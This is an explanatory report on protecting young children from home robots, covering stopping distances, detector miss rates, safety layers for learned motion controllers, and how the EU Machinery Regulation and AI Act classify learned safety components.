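IEC is also turning the 2019 specification into a full international standard. Voting on the draft, *Varnost strojev* (2026), closed on 1 May 2026. The draft keeps the annex on children and adds requirements on security weaknesses. The catalogue lists September 2027 as the publication date.

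A maker can also use the tests of obstacle avoidance and lighting effects in IEC 62849, a performance standard for household robots. But the standard sets no safety requirements, and a robot that avoids a test obstacle may still fail to detect a child.

### Can the robot stop in time?

Even a robot that detects children perfectly needs distance to stop. Suppose a robot moves at 0.8 m/s towards a child who is running towards it at 1.6 m/s. The sensors, software and brakes take 0.3 s to react, and the robot then slows at 2 m/s². It travels 0.4 m before it stops, and the child runs about 1.1 m in that time, so the robot must detect the child more than 1.5 m away to stop before they collide.

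During the delay, the robot covers 0.24 m and the child 0.48 m. Braking takes another 0.4 s (0.8 divided by 2), in which the robot covers 0.16 m and the child 0.64 m. The total is 1.52 m. In general, for a robot at speed v, a child at speed c, a delay t and a deceleration a, the necessary separation is:

S = (v + c)t + v²/2a + cv/a

The child's movement accounts for 1.12 m of the 1.52 m separation. A designer who tests only with a stationary dummy would get a separation of 0.40 m and think the robot was safe.

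| Robot's speed | Child standing still | Child running at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.96 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.52 m |
| 1.4 m/s (NEO's walking speed) | 0.91 m | 2.51 m |

The last row optimistically assumes that a walking humanoid can brake as evenly as a wheeled robot without falling over. Older children also run faster, and a child running at 3 m/s would need 2.5 m of separation from the robot moving at 0.8 m/s.

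If the child instead comes round the end of a sofa 1 m away, the delay uses up 0.72 m, leaving 0.28 m. The robot brakes for only 0.12 s before the collision and is still moving at about 0.55 m/s. The closing speed at impact is about 2.15 m/s, compared with 2.4 m/s without braking. In the simple contact formula, force is proportional to closing speed, so flawless detection would have reduced the force by about 10%.

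Stopping completely would have reduced it by only a third, because the child would still run into the robot at 1.6 m/s. With a heavy robot, stopping has a greater benefit than this reduction alone, because it also keeps the robot from pushing a child over backwards or rolling over one who has fallen.

Faster software has a limited effect on the delay. The newer detector in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* processed 76 images a second on a graphics processor, or one every 13 milliseconds. More of the delay may come from waiting for several images to give the same result, which prevents false alarms. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.24 m to the separation in this example.

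Lower speed helps more. A robot moving at 0.43 m/s could stop just in time for a child who appears 1 m away. A maker could therefore have the robot slow down wherever its view is short, such as at doorways and the ends of furniture. This works without recognising anyone, because the robot only has to measure how far its view extends.

### How many misses are too many?

If a child approaches the robot twice an hour and the system misses 1% of approaches, it misses one every 50 hours. PL d, a level designers often use for protective stops, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The detector's miss rate is 20,000 times that limit. To meet it, the detector would have to miss fewer than one approach in two million.

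The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a performance level mainly reflects hardware faults, and a detector can miss a child even when every component works. ISO's draft guidance bases the calculation on inputs such as the average time before a component fails dangerously, the share of faults that the system's own checks catch, and faults that disable two channels at once.

The two kinds of failure also behave differently over time. A stuck relay stays stuck until someone repairs it, while a detector that misses a child in one image may detect the child in the next. Brandão notes that a moving vehicle gets several chances in this way. But the misses are not independent, because the same conditions can affect many images. A child under a blanket looks much the same in ten consecutive images, and a hallway that is too dark for the detector one night will still be too dark the next.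 If the misses were independent, a detector that missed 44% of children in each image would miss a child in ten images running only about once in 3,700 times.

Finally, neither figure is a count of injuries. Most missed approaches end harmlessly because the child turns away or the robot is standing still. Even if only one miss in a thousand led to a dangerous contact, the rate would be 0.00002 an hour, 20 times the PL d ceiling. The exact ratio depends on guesses, but better guesses are unlikely to close so wide a gap. A robot strong enough to injure a child seriously should not have child detection as its only protection.

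IEC TS 62998-1 partly combines the two kinds of rate. It limits how often environmental interference may cause a sensor to lose its detection capability, and it sets minimum probabilities that the sensor's decisions are correct. These requirements are more useful than a performance level for the electronics alone, as long as the manufacturer's limits of use include small children.

### Testing detection on the robot itself

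A maker should test the finished robot and count misses per approach, because a robot has several chances to detect a child during an approach but must do so in time to stop, and results for single images reflect neither fact. In each trial, a child-sized dummy moves towards the robot, and the tester records the dummy's distance when the robot starts to respond. If the robot responds too late to stop in time, the trial counts as a miss, even if the software eventually labels the dummy correctly.

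The trials should include the cases most likely to fail: crawling, sitting with the back to the robot, lying under a blanket, wearing a dinosaur costume and coming round a corner. Each should be repeated in the dark. The body sizes in the IEC annex can help in choosing dummies. Dummies don't breathe, give off heat or move quite like toddlers, so a system that uses radar or thermal cameras needs more realistic ones. If their parents agree, the maker can also record real children near the robot with its motors disabled and check what the software would have done.

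With no misses in 300 independent approaches, the maker can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in two million would take about six million approaches without a miss, more than any laboratory will run. The 300 approaches also have to resemble those in real homes. Repeating one approach 300 times with the same dummy in the same tidy test room mostly shows that the robot can detect that dummy in that room.

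## Keeping a learned controller within limits and getting it approved

A child detector only signals that a child is nearby. In a growing number of home robots, a learned system then controls how the arms, wheels or legs move. That system has no explicit rules about children, so engineers have to build any such rules into another part of the robot.

### How a learned controller moves a robot

A typical learned controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Many times a second, it takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and often an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", then outputs the next target for each joint. Ordinary motor electronics move the joints to those targets.

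Engineers set the network's numbers by training it. In imitation learning, people guide a robot through a task many times, and the network is adjusted until its outputs resemble their demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the network tries movements, usually in simulation, and a scoring program rewards the ones that work.

No part of the trained network corresponds to a rule such as "move slowly near a face". If the robot is gentle near people, it is because gentle movements were common in the training data or earned a higher score. A network trained on adults in tidy rooms may behave quite differently when a toddler grabs the robot's wrist. Errors can also build up, because each movement changes the next camera image and can take the robot further from the situations in its training.

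### Why test runs cannot set a limit

If a maker records 10,000 movements and none is dangerous, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are dangerous. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, as in Rachman and colleagues' example, could still make up to about three dangerous movements a day.

More tests lower this figure, but only for homes like the ones in the tests, because the calculation assumes that the test movements are a random sample of the movements the robot will make in use. A maker cannot sample movements from homes it has never seen, such as one where a child hangs a towel over the robot's head. When the European Commission proposed replacing the old machinery law in its *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021), its reasons included similar doubts about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

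Tests are still worth running because they find bad behaviour that engineers can correct. But they cannot show how bad the worst movement could be. To know that, the maker needs a limit on movement that holds whatever the network outputs.

### A separate safety layer

If a robot's motors are too weak to hurt anyone, the hardware itself keeps the learned controller within safe limits. For a stronger robot, engineers usually add a safety layer, a simpler program between the controller and the motors. The controller proposes a movement, and the safety layer allows it, slows it down or stops the robot. Because the layer is short and follows written rules, engineers can inspect all of it and run it on separate electronics with a suitable performance level.

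What the layer has to measure depends on the type of limit:

| Limit | What the layer measures | Does it work if the robot misses a child? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed top speed | the robot's own joints and wheels | yes |
| Fixed force or torque | motor current or joint torque | yes for squeezing, but too late for the first blow |
| No-go area | the robot's own position | yes |
| Lower speed when someone is close | the position of everyone nearby | no |

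The force limit acts too late to soften a blow because the robot can measure contact only after it touches someone. Thumm and colleagues cite tests in which robots that stopped on sensing a collision reacted too slowly to reduce the initial peak force much. The layer therefore has to limit the robot's speed before contact, and can use the force limit to prevent crushing afterwards.

Thumm and colleagues built one of the more thorough safety layers, called SARA shield, for robot arms. In every control cycle it goes through these steps:

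1. It turns the controller's proposal into a short movement and adds a braking movement that brings the arm to a standstill.
2. It calculates every place that the arm and the person could reach in that time. The person's possible positions depend on an assumed top speed, for example 1.6 m/s for any part of the body.
3. If the two could meet, it works out whether the arm could clamp the person or only bump into them, and whether the arm's kinetic energy would be below the limit for that part of the body.
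4. If the movement passes, the arm carries it out. If not, the arm follows the last braking movement that passed.

The arm starts from a standstill and never begins a movement without an approved way to stop. It therefore stays within the limits in every cycle, whatever the network proposes. The proof does not depend on how engineers trained the network, so it still holds if they retrain it.

In the researchers' experiments, the arm worked much faster than with earlier methods while its energy on contact stayed below the injury thresholds. Much of the gain came from allowing more speed when the person could move away than when the arm could clamp them. A safety layer that cannot distinguish these cases has to apply the lower clamping speed limit every time, which is sensible anyway near toddlers who sit against walls and sofas.

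### What the guarantee depends on

A rough calculation shows how the layer would work near a child. Suppose a humanoid's hand hits a head held against a wall, with 1 kg of the arm's mass contributing to the impact. By the simple contact formula, the hand must slow to about 0.34 m/s before contact to stay within the adult limit of 130 N. If the hand is moving at 2 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 10 m/s², it must start reacting when a person approaching at 1.6 m/s is about 0.8 m away.

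A child running at 3 m/s is faster than the designers' proof assumes, so its guarantee no longer holds. If the layer still acts only once the child is 0.8 m away, the robot's hand will be moving at about 1.3 m/s when they meet, nearly four times the permitted speed. Even if the proof assumes the correct approach speed, the layer limits only the robot's speed, and the child's own speed adds to the impact.

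Pagliarani and Stölzle's group reviews such conditions more generally. According to Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, the guarantees of safety filters depend on four things:

- An accurate model of the robot and the contact. If the robot picks up a full saucepan but the layer assumes an empty hand, it underestimates the energy of a blow.
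- Being able to observe what matters. A child under a table may be missing from the calculation altogether.
- Enough computing power to finish each check before the next movement.
- Motors and brakes strong enough to carry out the stop, including with a heavy load.

Observation is the hardest of these in a home. SARA shield relies on knowing the person's position within a fixed error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, although the researchers say the method also works with laser scanners or depth cameras. In a living room, a distance-based layer cannot keep the arm away from a child the sensors have missed. A layer that always applies the strictest speed and force limits avoids this problem but makes the robot slower.

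SARA shield also treats a stopped arm as safe. That holds for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid's safety layer would have to end each movement in a crouch or another stable posture.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest handling uncertainty with a safety margin, which for force is 1 minus the ratio of the predicted force to the limit. With a limit of 35 N and a predicted force of 28 N, the margin is 0.2. The robot estimates a cautious lower bound for the margin and acts only if that bound is above zero. Otherwise, it does something safer. This doesn't prove that the robot will stay within the limit. If the bound is meant to be wrong no more than 1% of the time, up to 100 of 10,000 daily movements could exceed the limit even if the estimate is well calibrated.

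They also warn against relying on the filter alone for safety. If the learned controller keeps sending it unsafe movement commands, the filter may intervene abruptly, stop the robot from doing useful work or find no safe alternative. Training the controller to stay within the same limits reduces these interventions, which makes the owner less tempted to switch the filter off.

### Wrong decisions in ISO 13482

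ISO 13482 treats a robot's wrong decisions as a separate hazard. Under the 2014 edition, a maker can reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. The 2024 draft also has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions.

It is much easier to demonstrate that a learned controller can do only limited harm than that it makes the right decisions. For example, a robot that tidies the floor has to decide whether a small pink object is a toy or a child's hand. The maker could improve the recognition software or fit a gripper that cannot close with more than 35 N. An assessor can check the gripper with a force gauge in a few minutes. Checking the software takes thousands of trials, and the result applies only to the objects and rooms in those trials.

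### When machine learning needs a notified body

The EU Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess six categories of product, listed in Part A of its Annex I and summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Two of them involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts and the guards on drive shafts.

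One of these two covers safety components that a company sells separately, such as a machine-learning person detector that other firms build into their robots. The other covers machinery with such a system already built in, but applies only to that system. A notified body would therefore have to examine a humanoid's child detector, but not its battery or the shape of its fingers.

A maker can avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards for Part B products but not for Part A products, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm.

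Much depends on what counts as a "safety function", which the European Union defines in the Regulation in a similar way to machine-safety standards. Slowing down because a child is near is clearly a safety function, but folding a towel is not, even though the robot could hurt someone while doing it.

### What Annex III requires

Annex III sets out the safety requirements for all machinery, whether or not a notified body assesses it. Several concern machines whose behaviour changes.

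The maker's risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, a phrase that IBF Solutions, an Austrian seller of compliance software, quotes from the annex. If a maker advertises that its robot will learn new chores, then before the first sale it must consider how those chores could harm a child.

The annex also forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, adds that makers must ensure that the machine logs its safety-related decisions and that people can still intervene. The machine must keep this log for a year, which would help investigators after an accident. The family of the girl whom a robot kicked in Xiangyang spent months asking for an operating log without getting one.

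The maker's risk assessment must also set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A controller may therefore learn a faster way to load a dishwasher, but it may not raise its own speed limit.

The annex requires makers to prevent hazardous contact with people and to consider the psychological stress of working near the machine. The measures must suit the situation, whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it directly. The annex sets no force limits for adults or children.

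These rules fit factories better than homes. A welding robot moves within a fenced cell, but a home robot moves wherever the family lets it go, including the nursery. A home robot's maker can define its task more usefully than its movement space, for example by excluding lifting people or carrying hot liquids.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. On a broad reading, it also covers models that are frozen after training, meaning their parameters no longer change. Most learned detectors on sale are probably frozen, so the choice of reading determines whether Part A applies to many of them or very few.

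The Commission's guide to the Regulation should help, though it won't be legally binding and the experts writing it have not agreed on the part on AI safety functions. In November 2025, the subgroup responsible for that part had 41 members and planned to set up three drafting teams, according to slides from the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025). By April 2026, the subgroup's leader had written a base text because of the "wide variety of positions", according to the Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The Commission's machinery experts approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but none covers AI, and the AI draft still lacked full approval in October, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

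Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the wide reading, which covers any system whose behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. This would include networks that engineers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* takes a similar position, with a working definition that covers training before or during use. Both organisations sell assessments of this kind, so they would gain business if authorities agreed with them.

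Their main argument is still a good one. DTI links the Part A rule to features of machine learning such as dependence on data, opacity and autonomy. A frozen detector is still fully dependent on data and fully opaque. If the training data included no crawling children, a detector can miss one whether or not it keeps learning after training.

The Regulation's wording is the best argument for the narrow reading. It refers to self-evolving behaviour *using* machine learning, and *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats self-evolving behaviour and the use of machine learning as separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would be redundant. The phrase "intended evolution" in Annex III also suggests something that changes during the machine's life, and a frozen model does not change.

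The wording therefore favours the narrow reading, but the purpose favours the wide one, and a court could choose either. A detector that never learns in the home but that the maker retrains and replaces every month is an awkward case in between, because each version is frozen but the robot's behaviour keeps changing.

A maker that uses a learned detector for safety would be wise to plan for the wide reading and talk to a notified body early. This wastes some money and time if the narrow reading prevails, but a maker that wrongly relies on the narrow reading will have sold robots without a compulsory assessment.

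### How the design changes the approval

The same network can need a notified body or not, depending on what the maker relies on it to do.

| Use of machine learning in the robot | Safety function? | Notified body under Part A? |
|---|---|---|
| Child detector that slows the robot and keeps learning at home | yes | yes |
| The same detector, frozen after training | yes | yes on the wide reading, no on the narrow one |
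| Motion controller behind conventional speed and force limits | no | no |
| Motion controller that the maker relies on to be gentle near children | probably | same as for the detector |

The design in the third row is the simplest to get approved. The learned controller handles the robot's ordinary tasks, and conventional software or hardware provides the protection. The maker has to show that the limits are low enough for a child and that the learned controller cannot bypass them. If the controller can write to the memory where the safety layer stores its speed limit, the two are not really separate.

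A detector that only adds caution is harder to classify. If the fixed limits already make the robot acceptably safe and the detector slows it further near children, the maker could argue that it does not rely on the detector for safety. But if the detector's failure increases the risk at all, it seems to fit the definition of a safety function. A maker might then leave the detector out to avoid the cost of an assessment, and children would lose a useful extra protection.

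The rule has a better effect on makers that are choosing their main protection. It makes a weak motor or a fixed speed limit cheaper to get approved than software that has to recognise a child, and the motor and speed limit are also easier to test.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act classifies an AI system in a toy as high-risk if it is a safety component and the toy requires third-party assessment. The same test applies to products under the other laws that the Act lists. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed how this works for machinery but left toys directly under the Act.

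| Legal status of the robot | Where the rules for a high-risk safety component come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | the AI Act itself | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | new requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |
| Household appliance with Wi-Fi | the AI Act, but the component is probably not high-risk | – |

The Commission must write the new machinery requirements to reflect those in the AI Act, which include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping logs, allowing human oversight, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rule on training data could matter most for child detection, because many image collections contain few children. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a maker can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show compliance, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

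Critics see the change as a loss of protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the decision to take machinery out of the Act's main list "so concerning" because AI increasingly does the job of mechanical safeguards. The high-risk rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway, because the European Union postponed them in the same amendments. The law also requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can yet check whether the protection will be equal. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, concludes that this depends on what the Commission writes.

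A home robot is unlikely to fall into any category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation other than those for "self-evolving" systems. If that disputed term is read narrowly, so that it excludes a frozen child detector, the robot does not need third-party assessment. The detector is then not high-risk, and the new AI requirements do not apply to it either.

A robot that counts as a household appliance may avoid the high-risk rules even more easily. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), radio equipment law lets makers check the safety of their own products even without harmonised standards. A child detector in a laundry-folding humanoid could therefore escape the high-risk rules, while the same detector in a much weaker toy would be subject to them.

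The same draft confirms that an AI safety component in a toy is high-risk whichever route the maker takes to assess the toy. The amendments add that this status does not by itself require a notified body to assess the toy.

The AI Act also defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission includes vision software that detects people near an industrial robot and slows or stops it. The Commission also includes AI that times lift doors, even if it is only meant to make the lift run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. Software that recommends music in a toy is not a safety component.

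A learned motion controller in a toy resembles the lift doors. It is probably a safety component if the toy's motors are strong enough for a bad command to hurt a child, for example by crushing a finger, and probably not otherwise. Under the draft, false negatives are also failures, so a detector that misses a child has failed even if all its circuits work.

A maker can keep selling an AI system without meeting the new rules if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the rules applied, as long as the design does not change significantly. A toy robot launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years under the old rules.

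### Software updates after sale

A maker can still replace a frozen model with a new one. The Machinery Regulation deals with this through "substantial modification", which it defines more narrowly than toy law does. The change must be unplanned, make the machine more dangerous, and require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

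As with toys, an update that the manufacturer planned does not count. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that the AI Act similarly does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. This makes sense for a specific plan, such as "the detector will learn to recognise more pushchairs, and we will test it in this way", but little sense for one that only promises "improved capabilities".

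In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the guide, reported "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings.

Planned updates still carry duties. The Regulation counts digital changes that the manufacturer foresees as part of the machine's lifetime, and the original risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The machine must keep a record of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload. As with toys, the manufacturer must tell the notified body that approved a learned detector before replacing the detector's model.

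Updates are much easier to manage if the maker separates the learned controller, which can change every month, from a locked safety layer, which accepts only signed updates that engineers have tested against the full set of contact limits. As long as the safety layer, the motors and the objects the robot may carry stay the same, a new controller cannot produce a faster or stronger movement than the maker has already assessed. The maker still has to run each new version on a real robot before release and check that the safety layer stops deliberately dangerous commands.

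Even with fixed limits, an update can change the probability of harm. Suppose an update teaches a robot that used to stay in the kitchen to follow a child from room to room. Its top speed and force are the same, but it now spends hours a day within the child's reach, on stairs and rugs where nobody tested it. The maker has to redo the risk assessment for that update, even if the safety software has not changed.

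## Choosing and combining safeguards for a given robot

A maker can combine physical limits, simple sensors, child detection and a safety layer, but no standard prescribes which ones to use together. Even the choice of tests depends on the maker's risk assessment, according to ISO's test guide for ISO 13482. It helps to consider each hazard separately, because a safeguard that prevents trapped fingers may not prevent a spilled cup of tea.

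### A procedure for each hazard

For each hazard, the maker can work down this list until the remaining risk is acceptable:

1. Describe the worst case within the robot's physical limits, with the smallest child, the heaviest load and a bad command.
2. Change the body so that the hazard disappears or its energy stays low for everyone.
3. Add simple sensing where it can act in time.
4. If the danger comes from what the robot carries, restrict what it may pick up and where it may put things down.
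5. Allow stronger or faster movement only where a barrier keeps children out.
6. Use child detection to make the robot gentler still, but never to raise a limit set in an earlier step.
7. If a serious risk remains, remove the function.

The table shows what each kind of safeguard can do about seven common hazards.

| Hazard | Limits that work for anyone | Simple sensing | What recognition adds |
|---|---|---|---|
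| Finger trapped in a joint | no reachable gap, or a closing force under about 35 N | joint reverses when it meets resistance | almost nothing |
| Blow to the head | low speed, light arms, thick padding | bumper stops the robot from pushing on | slowing down before contact |
| Robot falls onto a child | low weight and height, wheeled base | tilt sensor starts a controlled crouch | keeping away from a child on the floor |
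| Swallowed part | parts that stay attached or are too big to swallow | none | almost nothing |
| Hot liquid or a knife in the robot's hand | lids and sheaths; force limits do not help | temperature sensor in the palm | knowing what the robot holds and who is near |
| Child climbs on the robot | no footholds, wide base, arms that give way | load sensor stops the robot from driving off | stopping before the child gets on |
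| Unsafe object handed to a toddler | putting things on a high surface instead; force limits do not help | gripper measures the object's width | knowing what the object is and who is taking it |

The main protection against trapped fingers, blows and swallowed parts is the design of the robot's body, so it works the same way whether a learned controller, a remote operator or an older sibling is directing the robot. Recognising the child does not help prevent them from swallowing a loose plastic eye, because they are allowed near the toy anyway.

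Children can be hurt climbing on a robot, as they can on ordinary furniture. Hawaii Pacific Health, an American hospital group, warns that falling televisions and heavy furniture badly injure thousands of young children each year, often while they are climbing. A robot can also drive off while a child is on it. temi's *Safety Warning*, for a wheeled home robot with a tray, prohibits placing a child on the tray or base, but a toddler can climb on without help. A load sensor would detect the extra 12 kg without the robot having to recognize that the load is a child.

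### Objects in the robot's hand

A robot pushing with 35 N through a soft 1 cm² pad exerts a pressure of 0.35 N/mm². The same push through a 0.1 mm² knife tip produces a thousand times that pressure. Hot tea can injure someone without any force.

The danger therefore depends on properties of the object, some of which are hard to see. According to a student robotics project at Carnegie Mellon University, lifting a rigid, closed box differs from lifting an open or soft container with something inside, even if the arm moves the same way.

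Makers often ban hazardous objects. temi tells owners not to put hot drinks or open containers of liquid on the tray. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, explains that NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy. Such a ban works only if something enforces it, and hot tea looks much like cold tea. A temperature sensor in the robot's palm could enforce part of the ban. Hawaii Pacific Health says that tap water above 120°F (about 49°C) can scald a child in seconds, so the robot could refuse to lift anything near that temperature. The sensor would miss a hot drink in an insulated cup, and no equally simple sensor identifies a knife.

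Handing something to a toddler is harder still, because the robot has to identify both the object and the person. A coin that is harmless to an eight-year-old can choke a one-year-old. If the robot measured each object's width with its gripper and kept back anything narrow, it would still hand over a plastic bag or a bottle of bleach.

A simpler rule is that the robot never hands anything to anyone and instead puts things at the back of a kitchen counter, but then it couldn't bring a glass of water to a grandparent in bed. Pagliarani and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a humanoid hands a cup to an elderly hospital patient. They set different limits for different groups and use the cautious limits when the robot can't tell how vulnerable someone is. In a home with a toddler, the robot would then apply the toddler's limits to anyone it couldn't identify.

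### The case for putting physical limits first

1X emphasizes physical design more than most humanoid makers do, and its NEO robot has a soft body and tendon drive. NEO failed to crush a walnut in a Wall Street Journal demonstration, and the newsletter The Uncanny Squad attributes this to a deliberate decision to make its fingers about as strong as a person's. That is modest for a robot but still too strong for a toddler's finger, since most adults can pinch harder than 35 N.

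The main engineering argument, from Pagliarani and colleagues, is that smooth shapes, low inertia and soft materials can reduce harm even when collision avoidance fails. These features also work in the dark, whereas temi tells owners not to use its robot in complete darkness.

Privacy law also complicates child detection. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* argues that an always-on robot can't reliably tell a child's face from an adult's at every moment, while American rules require verifiable parental consent for passive data collection from children under 13. A visiting child's parents may never have been asked for consent. A sensor that only measures height and stores nothing might avoid some of the problem.

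Pagliarani and colleagues warn that people tend to see soft robots as safe, although softness alone does not limit how hard a robot can push. They cite a caregiving study in which one brief session with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. A parent who trusts a cuddly robot may leave it alone with a toddler for longer, so its soft cover needs to protect the child as well as the parent expects.

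### The case for recognising people

Paez-Granados and Billard, who ran the crash tests with a child dummy, want both kinds of safeguard. In their model, a speed limit around vulnerable people was the most effective measure, followed by the choice of cover material. They suggest that regulators test covers for impact absorption, as they do playground surfaces. The robot has to identify vulnerable people to apply the speed limit, so they also call for software that classifies people by age or gender within privacy rules.

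That argument is strongest for the machines studied. A delivery robot on a pavement has to keep up with adult pedestrians, and a speed that is safe for toddlers would make it nearly useless. The argument is weaker for a robot that folds laundry, which rarely needs to walk at 1.4 m/s.

In a May 2026 IEEE Spectrum interview, republished by Robotics Center, Jae-Seong Lee argues that safety "emerges from the relationship" between person and robot, because each changes what the other does next. A robot that backs away from a toddler, for instance, may start a game of chase. Lee wants engineers to ask whether the robot stays safe across the full range of people and conditions it will meet, and argues that restricting it to factory-like conditions would make it less useful. In the slide deck *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, a specialist at the standards body ASTM, also wants standards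 to guide behaviour as well as hardware.

Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks robots need to learn from every failure in homes full of children, pets and clutter. Koetsier reports that Cass thinks a robot relying on collision avoidance has gone wrong at an earlier stage, and that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and using such data. iMerit would gain from more of this work, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

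Lee and Cass are right that force limits don't cover hazards such as a chase or a cup of tea. But neither offers a test that a maker could pass before selling the robot, and learning from failures, as Cass proposes, requires failures to happen near children. If the robot is slow and soft, most of those failures will be harmless bumps that engineers can still learn from. Physical limits would therefore make Cass's approach acceptable in a home with a toddler.

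Relying on avoidance also makes robots less useful. Pagliarani and colleagues note that robots which only avoid contact may stop or retreat so often that people cannot work with them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. That might matter little in a warehouse aisle where people seldom walk, but in a family kitchen the robot would be stopped for much of the evening. A robot that is gentle enough to touch can keep working when people are close to it.

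### Does child detection make a miss more harmful?

A designer who trusts a detector may let the robot move faster whenever it detects no child. If the detector misses a child, a collision will then be harder than it would have been with a robot that had no detector. Makers are tempted to allow the extra speed because it is much of a detector's value to them. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend giving more weight to task speed when people are far enough away and their movements are certain enough.

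In the table, a 30 kg robot with a soft pad hits the head of a child standing in the open. The table uses the simple contact formula and the same pad stiffness as before (10 N/mm). It assumes that the detector misses 6% of children, roughly the rate in the daycare test, and that all three robots have the same number of collisions.

| Speed rule | Force if detected | Force if missed | Average force | Blows above the adult limit of 130 N |
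|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s always | 122 N | 122 N | 122 N | none |
| 0.24 m/s near a detected child, otherwise 0.8 m/s | 37 N | 122 N | 42 N | none |
| 0.24 m/s near a detected child, otherwise 1.4 m/s | 37 N | 213 N | 47 N | 6 in 100 |

Even the fastest robot exerts much less force on average than the one without a detector. If harm were proportional to energy, the fastest robot would be safer as long as its detector missed fewer than about 31% of children.

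But harm rises much more steeply than that. In the crash tests, roughly quadrupling the energy made a serious head injury more than a hundred times as likely. A few hard blows can therefore do more damage than many soft ones, so the worry about detection is justified whenever a maker uses detection to raise the robot's speed.

The middle rule avoids the problem because the detector can only slow the robot down. Grip force can have the same problem. If a gripper closes with 35 N near a detected child and 140 N otherwise, it squeezes an undetected child's finger with four times the force. If the robot exceeds a contact limit when a tester disconnects the detector, its safety depends on detection, regardless of what the maker claims in its documents.

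### Working through a 30 kg humanoid

A maker applying the procedure to a humanoid of NEO's size could cover the joints to remove most finger traps, but the hand would still have to close. With grip force capped at 35 N and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the hand can hold about 3.6 kg, or 1.8 kg with a safety factor of two. 1X lists an arm payload of 18 lb (8 kg), so with that safety factor the cap cuts the payload by more than three quarters for anything the robot has to pinch. The reduction is smaller for a basket that rests on the forearms.

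The arms need their own force limit. An arm that can hold up 8 kg can press a child against a wall with about 80 N, more than the adult limit of 65 N for squeezing the face. Two arms limited to 35 N each at the hand could together lift about 7 kg, but the maker would still have to keep children's hands away from the elbows, where the force is higher.

The strictest speed limit applies when a child's head is against a wall. With the soft pad and the robot's whole mass behind it, the formula gives 130 N at about 0.24 m/s. A bare hand holding a hard 1 kg object has almost the same limit if another 1 kg of the arm moves with it. A person would find walking at 0.24 m/s frustratingly slow, but few chores are urgent, and Fortune already describes NEO as moving slowly.

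None of this reduces the danger of the robot falling. Having the robot work in a crouch at half its height would roughly halve the energy it releases if it topples. Replacing the legs with a wide wheeled base would reduce the danger more. A maker that still chooses legs has to keep the robot away from children playing on the floor, and a stair gate is better suited to that than a camera.

Loose parts undergo the toy safety tests. A two-year-old hanging from an arm adds a load equal to 40% of the robot's weight, well off centre. The arm should give way, and the robot should stop walking and keep its balance rather than sit down, which could crush the child.

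The maker bans the robot from carrying hot drinks, knives and small items, and has it put what it does carry on a counter. The ban must also apply to the remote operator, who might lift a kettle without knowing it has just boiled. Road to VR expects 1X's own restrictions to rule out making a soufflé or helping to move a bedside table.

The resulting robot is slow. It can fold laundry, pick up large toys and carry a half-full basket, but it can't cook or lift a grandparent. Which of three designs the maker should consider depends on whether those tasks are enough.

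### Three designs compared

| Design | What happens when detection fails | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
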